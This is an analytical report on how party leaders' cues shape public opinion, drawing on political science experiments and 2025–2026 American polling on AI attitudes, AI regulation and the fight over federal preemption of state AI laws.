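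The result for people who knew little about politics is compatible with Zaller's theory, even though the theory predicts that attentive people respond most to divided leaders. Attentive people are usually more likely to receive a cue, but the experiment gave it to everyone. Once people have received a message, the theory predicts that those who know less will resist it less.

Barber and Pope repeated the experiment around the 2018 midterm elections and report the results in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023). They asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues, then showed them cues a few weeks later. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0, so an effect of 0.32 is equivalent to 16 in every 100 people switching sides. The table converts the effects on Republicans this way.

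| Position attributed to Trump | Republicans who cared "not at all" about the issue | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 16 in 100 switch to the liberal side | 11 in 100 |
| Conservative | 3 in 100 switch to the conservative side | 9 in 100 |

Barber and Pope conclude that caring about an issue reduces the effect of a leader's cue by about 30% when the cue goes against the party's usual ideology, and increases it when the cue fits. The evidence for both claims is thin. People said they cared "not at all" in only 3% of the ratings, and the margins of error overlap so much that either difference could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger that Republicans moved towards liberal policies when they heard that Trump supported them, including on issues they cared about a lot. But the experiment used only one leader, so it can't show how much of the effect came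 from Trump personally and how much from the party.

Parties rarely reverse their position on a major issue, and when they do, researchers usually haven't measured public opinion beforehand. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, avoided this problem by interviewing the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, in the hope that a party would change course. Parties including the prime minister's then unexpectedly announced that they wanted to halve a widely used unemployment insurance programme and, later, to abolish a popular early retirement scheme.

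Slothuus and Bisgaard compared how support for the cuts changed among supporters of the parties that had switched and among similar people whose party had not. This comparison cancels out events that affected everyone. They estimated that the switch raised support by about 15 points on both issues. In one case, the interviews before and after the announcement were less than two months apart. Many of the people who changed their views went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

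This is stronger evidence than an experiment that shows people one sentence about a leader. But the 15 points include the effect of everything else the parties did, such as explaining the cuts and defending them in the news. Parties may also reverse course only when they expect their supporters to accept it. Contrary to what Zaller's theory would suggest, different kinds of supporters responded similarly, perhaps because the news was so prominent that even inattentive people heard it.

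In *Party over Pocketbook* (2021), Slothuus and Bisgaard found that party cues moved opinion at least as much as in earlier studies, even on issues with major consequences for people's own lives. But the cues did not lead people to go against their self-interest. A party can apparently change its supporters' opinion of a benefit cut more easily than persuade the people who would lose the benefit.

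### When an argument competes with a cue

None of these studies shows that people ignore what a policy does. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), by the political scientist John Bullock, reports two experiments that varied both what a proposed policy would do and which party's politicians supported it. When people had information about the policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues didn't stop them from thinking about the policy. In survey experiments about real ballot initiatives, voters also moved away from their party's position when the policy information gave them a good reason to.

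Bullock also concluded that people rarely have much information about policies, which helps explain how cues can be so powerful outside experiments. Experiments give participants a clear description of a policy, but a voter may hear several times a week that the president opposes a bill and never hear what is in it.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether arguments persuade people less when their party's leader takes the opposite position. They used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and the leader was Trump or Joe Biden, depending on the respondent's party. The leader's opposing cue did not make the messages less persuasive, and this held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, explains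 that people treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and found that the result held under several additional checks.

The result fits poorly with Zaller's Receive–Accept–Sample model, in which a cue from one's own party should help a person resist an argument. But it is less reassuring for campaigners than it sounds, because a leader's opposition can outweigh an argument without weakening it. Suppose an argument raises support for a law by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 10. If the two effects simply add up, people who encounter both end up 6 points less supportive than they were at the start.

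In a real campaign, a leader would also give reasons for their position. The researchers acknowledge that the cues in their experiment came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually provide. So the experiment is good evidence that a leader's position doesn't stop an argument from persuading people, but weaker evidence about how well arguments work against a whole party's campaign.

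Zaller has also become more cautious about how much leaders control public opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), a reassessment of the book, Zaller defends the core of the model but concedes that the book overstated the importance of the opinions it explains, the positions people state in surveys after hearing from leaders. The book also understated the force of opinions that leaders can't easily shape and that people may struggle to put into words. For example, a resident angry about electricity bills may have no position on energy policy to give a pollster, but can still vote against the politician responsible.

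### How climate change divided the parties

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two fifths of Republicans.

Leaders had started to divide before most of their supporters did. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. In autumn 1997, before the Kyoto climate talks, the Clinton administration, with Gore as vice president, campaigned for action on warming, and its critics campaigned against it. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) found that average opinion changed little, but that strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it, much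 like in the example of a two-sided campaign above.

*Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyses congressional floor speeches about climate change from 1996 to 2015, tracking how often each party raised the subject and which words they used. Attention in Congress rose and fell with news stories and outside events, so leaders were partly reacting to these rather than setting the agenda by themselves.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) found that changes in public scepticism about climate change were linked to cues from leaders of both parties, but most strongly to cues from Democrats, even among Republican voters. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986, and used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible influences on it. They interpret this as a backlash, in which Republicans learned that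 climate change was a Democratic cause and moved the other way.

Polls and news coverage can rise and fall together without one causing the other. For instance, a proposed carbon tax could prompt both Democratic speeches and Republican opposition. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, which supports a causal explanation. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the sample wasn't representative of the country.

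Their account conflicts with a popular explanation that blames misinformation from conservatives and the fossil fuel industry. Merkley and Stecula argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is little evidence that this campaign "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way". The two explanations could both be true, because this claim covers only direct influence. A campaign that persuaded Republican politicians, donors and commentators could have influenced voters through them, even if few voters saw its material. It could also have given Republican voters an answer to Democratic arguments they already wanted to reject.

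### When leaders also disagree within their own party

In the two-sided example, each party's leaders all took the same position. Suppose instead that 60% of the messages from the first party's leaders support the law and 40% oppose it, while the second party's leaders split 40 to 60. The average movement among attentive supporters of the first party is then

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.08

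where the first term comes from their own leaders and the second from the other party's. The average for the second party's attentive supporters is −0.08. The gap is 0.16, a fifth of the 0.80 that united parties produced, and among inattentive people it is only 0.04.

Attentive people can still disagree with one another. They hear trusted leaders on both sides, so some move towards the law and others away from it, and many who now disagree belong to the same party. The theory predicts a small gap between the parties but a wide spread of opinion. A split among leaders also makes party a less useful shortcut. Barber and Pope cite a 2020 study by Alexander Agadjanian in which conflicting information from within a party weakened the effect of its cues. Arguments about the policy itself could then have more influence, at least on the people who hear them.

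Climate change suggests that division among one party's leaders may not be enough to keep the two parties' supporters from moving apart. Republican leaders were still divided in 2008, when their presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions, yet Republican voters were already far more sceptical than Democrats. Backlash against the other party's message could explain this. Suppose one party's leaders all support a law, while the other party's leaders split evenly, so that their messages cancel out. Attentive supporters of the united party move towards the law by 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If supporters of the divided party sometimes accept the united party's message, they move towards the law by 0.16, and the gap is 0.40. If they react against it just as often, they move away by 0.16, and the gap is 0.72, nearly as large as if the two parties' leaders had been united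 on opposite sides.

The model also gives every leader equal influence, but a president gets far more news coverage than a senator. If a president takes a clear side and the rest of the party takes the same side, the Danish evidence suggests that many supporters could follow within a couple of months. On an issue such as AI, the party gap should grow first among people who follow political news closely.

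## Is opinion on AI starting to divide by party?

Since Donald Trump returned to office, American polls have shown Republicans becoming more favorable to AI and Democrats less favorable on general questions about it. The polls show much less division over regulation. The shift in general attitudes is what we would expect if voters take their opinions from party leaders, because Trump has promoted AI and opposed most regulation of it. But the evidence that leaders caused either pattern is weak.

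### What voters have heard

Trump's message changed several times in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes him raging online that week against "doomers". On 29 September he signed an accord of voluntary commitments with AI companies (law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). He argued at a summit with the companies that they should "self-regulate" (Navigator Research, 2026, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*).

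On 4 October Trump announced a government task force on AI (Washington Examiner 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

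Trump opposed strong binding rules throughout, but he moved from denying the danger to something closer to saying it could be managed. A supporter who heard only his September remark would have received quite a different cue from one who heard only his remark about guardrails.

Republicans disagree among themselves about AI. Senator Josh Hawley calls it a threat. Republican leaders have twice failed to attach preemption to must-pass bills, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. Democrats are divided too. Rothschild says they talk up the urgency of the issue but are "all over the map" on what to do.

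Federal preemption of state AI laws is the AI issue closest to having a clear party line. In late 2025, Republicans wanted to put it in the annual defence bill and Democrats opposed this. Even then, the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) thought it worth asking voters whether Democratic leaders in Congress should block the policy or negotiate a compromise.

The public should divide less by party when leaders disagree within their own party than when the two parties' leaders take opposite positions. So the theory predicts a clear party gap on whether AI is a good thing, since the president has been enthusiastic about it for two years, and a smaller gap on rules for AI.

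### Attitudes to AI since 2023

Measuring a trend requires repeating the same question, and Pew has the longest such series by party. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, and by June 2026 Democrats were 7 points more likely to feel this way.

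The Republican figure peaked at 59% in 2023, Mahoning Matters reports, which implies a Democratic figure of about 44%. By 2026 the Republican figure had fallen 10 points to 49% and the Democratic figure had risen about 12 points to 56%, while the national figure was 52% in both years. Nearly all of the Republican drop had happened by June 2025. Since then the gap has opened mostly because Democrats have become more worried.

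The Harris Poll's annual survey of company reputations also shows a growing partisan gap. In 2024, Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did, and in 2026 they rated it 12 points higher, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. The Harris Poll (2026) says technology companies used to have better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans, and attributes the reversal partly to the administration's embrace of AI and partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power.

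About 325 people rate each company. If about 130 of them come from each party and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 5 points, so a 12-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Harris also found in spring 2026 that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. These figures measure change in opinion, not how many people like AI. The 44% would include a Republican who went from hating AI to disliking it, but not one who had liked it all along. People are also bad at reporting how their own opinions have changed. The Washington Times (2026) reported from the same survey that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but none of the figures it gives supports that.

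Anthropic is an exception, with a party gap of only 1 point. Early in 2026 it angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A small gap makes sense if Republicans like AI companies partly because the president does. But Harris collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, so some respondents may have answered before hearing about the dispute. Anthropic was also new to the survey, so there is no earlier gap to compare.

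The most detailed series comes from the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones, whose automated survey asks 11 new American adults every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" (Jones 2024, *Support for AI Development*). By the end of May 2026, the survey had 8,551 respondents. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, with the decline starting around April 2025.

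Republicans overtook Democrats in December 2024 and have stayed ahead. Jones's respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and aren't fully representative. Each monthly average is also rough, because only about 330 people a month are split between the parties. But the difference between the parties' trends over the whole period is too large to attribute to chance. Acquiescence bias can't easily explain it either, because Democrats would have had to become less inclined to agree with statements in general.

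### Cues or a change of government?

That crossing is hard to explain by Trump's statements alone, because in December 2024 he had won the election but not taken office. Jones suggests that people may support powerful new technologies more when their own party holds power, which could happen without any cue about AI. A Republican might reason that the benefits of AI will now go to people like them, or that the government will now stop the worst abuses. Trust in the government to regulate AI also changed sides with the presidency, which fits the same explanation.

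Jones also suggests, among other possibilities, that Elon Musk's growing association with AI put Democrats off. That would be a cue of sorts from a businessman, and it would work by repelling the other side. Merkley and Stecula found something similar on climate change, where Republicans seemed to react against Democratic messages. Democrats account for most of the past year's growth in the Pew gap, so a reaction against Trump and his allies may now matter more than loyalty to him.

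Some of the change may come from people joining or leaving the party rather than changing their minds about AI. Repeated polls compare the Republicans of 2023 with those of 2026, who are partly different people. If voters who dislike AI left the party, its average opinion of AI would become more favourable even if no individual's opinion changed.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February–March and June–July 2026. Data like these could show how much of the change is of this kind.

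### Has regulation become partisan?

In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, while 26% wanted it to stay out of the way. The 3-point rise is within the margin of error. But Rasmussen did its interviews in the week after the president's "hoax" remark attacking the doomers, and overall support had not visibly fallen. The national total could still hide opposite movements in the two parties, as it did in the Pew series.

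A single poll can put an upper limit on how far Republicans have followed Trump on AI regulation, though it can't show a trend. In the Politico Poll of May 2026, only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and leave it to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies. Someone who agrees with Trump could still choose broad principles, so these voters may disagree a good deal about actual rules.

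Republicans had firmer views when asked about a specific danger in ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned. Of 750 Republican voters, 81% thought the government should be able to delay an AI system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Most people would find that hard to oppose, because the question assumes that the experts are right and that the delay ends once the risk is addressed.

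In Annenberg's early 2026 survey, similar majorities in both parties said the government had done too little, according to ScienceBlog. The parties therefore seem to be dividing in the order that the cues would suggest, first over the technology and later, if at all, over rules. Republican state legislators who passed chatbot laws in 2026 may have helped prevent a split over rules by giving their voters a cue in favour of regulation.

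### The weeks after the "hoax" remark

*Trump and AI* (2026) asked likely voters four questions on 15 and 16 September, a day or two after Trump's remark. Safety was the priority for 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats. Only 18% of Republicans prioritized innovation.

Responses to another question help explain why so few Republicans sided with the president. When the pollsters asked what Trump himself gave priority to, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. More than half of his party's voters had not picked up the position he had been taking all year or, in Zaller's terms, had not received the cue. Some may have paid no attention, and others may have assumed that a president they liked must agree with them.

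The same poll found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure. Many Republicans therefore trust Trump in general but have no view of his AI policy. They are the most likely to follow him if he makes that policy clearer.

Navigator Research found a sharp movement among Republicans over the following weeks.

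| Republicans' view of AI | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 55% | 38% | +17 |
| September 2026 | 47% | 48% | −1 |
| 1–5 October 2026 | 54% | 39% | +15 |

The October interviews began two days after Trump's summit, which suggests that the recovery was a response to it, but this is uncertain. The recovery was 16 points, only slightly more than the margin of error on a change in the net figure, which would be about 13 points if each poll included about 400 Republicans. Republicans may also have returned to their usual opinion as the alarm faded after September, when several heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown and warnings about the technology filled the news. And 59% of Americans told Navigator that they had heard little or nothing about the summit and the order Trump signed there.

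Other Americans probably moved in the same direction as Republicans. The net figure for the whole country rose by 10 points, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were 45% of the sample, their 16-point rise would account for about 7 of those points, and the net figure for everyone else must have risen by about 5. A purely partisan cue should have left Democrats' views unchanged or pushed them the other way.

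Republican opinion hardly changed from December to October. That agrees with the Pew series, in which most of the change among Republicans had happened by mid-2025. There is less data on Democrats. Navigator Research put them at a net +2 in December 2025, a 15-point gap with Republicans. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. These two polls can't establish that the gap grew, even though it looks much wider in the second, because the pollsters used different samples.

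None of these polls reports the party gap separately for attentive and inattentive people, so they can't test Zaller's prediction that the gap should be widest among the attentive. Fox found that Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement were slightly more favourable to AI than Republicans in general (57% compared with 53%), but identifying with MAGA indicates loyalty rather than attention to politics.

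### Which party do voters trust?

When the parties have settled positions on an issue, most voters can say which party they prefer on it. Polls from 2026 differ on which party leads on AI. The table includes the *New York Times*/Siena poll that Rothschild reports, the AP-NORC poll and one from Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
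|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator, early October | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| Fox News, 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% |

The polls range from a 2-point Republican lead to a 13-point Democratic lead. Rasmussen describes a "significant advantage" for Democrats. Some of the variation must come from differences in the questions. Nearly all of Fox's respondents chose a party, whereas AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither. Navigator's Republican option was "Trump and Republicans", which may have put off people who like the party more than the president.

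Timing could matter too. The *Times* poll came out the day after Trump's "hoax" remark, so most of its interviews probably took place before he made it. Quinnipiac's poll came out two weeks later. Trump may have lost his party some support on the issue, but pollsters' results differ by several points on most subjects, and none of them published a before-and-after comparison.

Navigator found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. That 44% matters more than which party leads, because many voters evidently don't yet see AI as one party's issue.

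### An experiment with a fictitious politician

Polls can't separate the effect of what leaders say from the effect of other events at the time. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of leaders' words by giving people statements at random. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, just before Trump's election.

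Some participants read nothing, while the others read a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

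In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows how each statement changed these percentages, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Same, US only | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
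| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 (could be chance) | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The statements changed opinions in the expected direction, but not by much, considering that everyone had to read and understand them. The effects were about twice as large among participants who made few mistakes on the questions. They may be more typical of people interested in politics, or just of people who take surveys seriously.

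None of the statements made people more willing to act. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did when a link appeared at the end of the survey.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the statements reduced polarization, which they measure by how often people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. That measure is closer to what this report calls spread than to a party gap. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic statement raised the share choosing the balanced petition by 3.9 percentage points, and the balanced statement raised it by 6.1. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect. People mostly moved away from what they had believed. For instance, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had started out pessimistic.

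However, polarization rose among people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. In the over-65 group, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by nearly 8 points.

About two months later, the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups' policy preferences. With about 750 people per group, the margin of error on a difference would be around 5 points. The follow-up could have missed a lasting effect of 2 or 3 points but probably not one as large as the original 6.7. A single statement in a survey also influences people much less than a leader who repeats a position for months.

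Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why politicians had mostly avoided AI. Taking a strong position moved people towards the middle and made some less willing to act, so a party had little to gain from it. This explanation was reasonable for 2024, when the main parties' platforms in all three countries barely mentioned AI. But by the 2026 American midterms, both parties were struggling with the unpopularity of data centres.

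The experiment provides little evidence about party cues, because Battiston and colleagues mention no party labels on the statements. More than four in five participants thought the survey had no political slant. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, which is what Zaller's theory would predict for a message without a party cue.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding party labels to proposed AI rules changes people's opinions of them. The cue theory's central prediction, that people will change their minds about an AI policy when their party's leader takes a side, is therefore untested.

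Several studies come close to testing whether people follow their party's position on AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about the same behaviour by Republican candidates. It also asked whether the development of powerful AI should be halted and banned for the time being. But the study attached party labels to the candidates who misused AI, not to the ban, so it tests whether people excuse their own party's misuse of AI rather than whether they adopt its position.

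Demand Progress told every respondent where each party stood on preemption. No comparison group answered the same question without that information, so there is no way to tell how much it changed the answers.

The Institute for Family Studies compared messages from well-known people in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, drawn from a national sample and from six states. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV, who said that AI must be designed for the human good, and with Hawley than with the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that AI may be one of the best things people have ever produced. This result fits the institute's opposition to preemption and to rapid, lightly regulated AI development. But the three messages differ in content as well as speaker, and few people would disagree that AI should serve the human good, whoever said it. To measure the pope's influence, the institute would have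 had to attribute his sentence to someone else for half the sample.

There is better evidence that the conditions for a party division exist. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues. They sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs about AI's economic effects. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs were associated with existing political preferences, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit that.

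An earlier version of the paper dates from 2024, so some of this alignment came before Trump's second term. The finding suggests that party differences over AI could grow out of older disagreements about markets and workers, even without cues from leaders.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because Trump has taken inconsistent positions on AI, as he had on the issues in Barber and Pope's experiments. Within the same month, he accepted guardrails and opposed robust regulation. Researchers could describe one rule, such as mandatory safety tests, to three groups of Republicans, and quote the first remark to one group, the second to another, and neither to the third. With about 400 Republicans in each group, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

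## Why does it matter which group is more divided?

Voters can agree on AI rules and still not get them, because officeholders write the laws, and divided officeholders usually leave existing law unchanged. A US federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both chambers. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). With 56, they would need at least four Republican senators to end debate on an AI bill and at least eleven to override a veto.

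Legislators can also share an aim and still fail to pass anything. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators want federal safety duties for AI companies but won't accept limits on state laws, 35 will accept the duties only if Congress also freezes state laws, and 25 want no duties at all. A bill with only the duties gets 40 votes, and a bill that also freezes state laws gets 35. Both fail, although 75 legislators want the duties.

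Something similar happened in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

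Party leaders can also stop a bill by not scheduling a vote. Saxena reported in September that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same week, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

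### The fight over state laws

The longest-running dispute is over federal preemption of state AI laws.

| Date | Attempt at preemption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Took effect, but is not a statute |
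| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft, with a three-year freeze | House Democrats rejected it |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Trahan is rewriting it to protect stronger state laws |

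The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium may overstate how much American politicians agree about AI, because supporters of a proposal gain little by voting for it once it is certain to lose. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, call Congress "essentially unanimous" in defeating the moratorium. But a few weeks earlier, the House had passed the budget bill with a moratorium in it by a single vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz had led the push for the moratorium, then voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

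Senators could also oppose this moratorium without opposing preemption. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, later wrote a federal AI bill that included preemption. According to Hayden (2026) in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, her version lets states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Republican leaders also tried again to pass preemption within months of the vote. The vote is therefore good evidence that almost no senator would defend a ten-year ban in a budget bill, but it gives little evidence about what they would accept instead.

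When Congress would not act, the president issued an order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No court had ruled on the administration's theory by late November.

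States can still weaken their laws without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI law. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices, which in EPIC's view dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Colorado's governor had asked for changes well before the order.

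Other states went ahead with AI laws. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027, with reports of safety incidents due within 72 hours (The Paypers 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Democrats control all three states, so their bills did not have to survive a contest for power between the parties. Connecticut's Democratic governor also signed a broad AI law after a technology trade group asked for a veto.

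Deadlock in Congress has suited most voters on state regulation of AI, because states could already regulate it. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, 62% said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home, as Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. The institute opposes broad preemption of state laws. But deadlock has also left a majority of voters without the federal safety rules they want.

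The next step may be a compromise called floor preemption, which Trahan proposed on 19 November. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the state duties it would affect concern risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the patchwork of state laws it has now. It probably would for any company operating in a state with stricter rules. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork to survive the midterms but think a federal standard is now possible.

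### Do politicians know what voters want?

Politicians may ignore a majority because they don't know it exists. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, and compared the guesses with estimates from a very large public survey.

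Politicians in both parties thought their voters were more conservative than those voters really were. The biggest errors were on guns. About 84% of people in the average district supported background checks for all gun sales, but politicians' average guess was about 48%. Politicians in more liberal districts did give more liberal estimates, but the estimates were too low nearly everywhere.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that the cause is which citizens contact politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House, and especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Republican politicians also made larger errors, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The pattern may be specific to the years studied, when conservative groups were organising hard against President Obama.

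More recent research gives less support to a general conservative skew. A researcher interviewed by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, described a "false consensus effect", in which elites assume that the public agrees with them. If this holds for AI, a divided elite will also disagree about what the public thinks. Suppose 65% of voters in a state want companies to test AI before using it for important decisions. Legislators who like the idea might guess 80%, and those who dislike it 45%. Both groups would believe they were representing their voters, and neither would feel pressure to compromise.

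No published survey appears to have asked legislators to estimate their constituents' views on AI. Such a survey would be fairly easy to run, because the Program for Public Consultation has already measured support for AI proposals in 11 states and 28 congressional districts. Researchers could ask the politicians who represent those places to guess the results. The politicians would need to see the exact question that voters answered, because someone who guesses that half of voters want "strict" regulation is not necessarily wrong if 80% want "guardrails".

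If officials misjudge how worried the public is about AI, it is hard to predict whether they will underestimate or overestimate it. Companies employ lobbyists, and officials rely on the academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how governments consult citizens about AI. That could lead officials to underestimate public worry. But an official whose town is fighting over a data centre may hear mostly from furious residents and overestimate it.

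### What gets a legislator's attention

Politicians who know little about AI have to learn about it from someone, and facts are not clearly better than stories at getting them to start learning. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who also worked on the survey of state legislators, sent about 7,300 legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with fact sheets. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank that sent the emails.

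The stories increased engagement by 30% over the comparison group, and expert information had about the same effect. Emails about social and ethical problems drew as much engagement as those about the economy and competition with China, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

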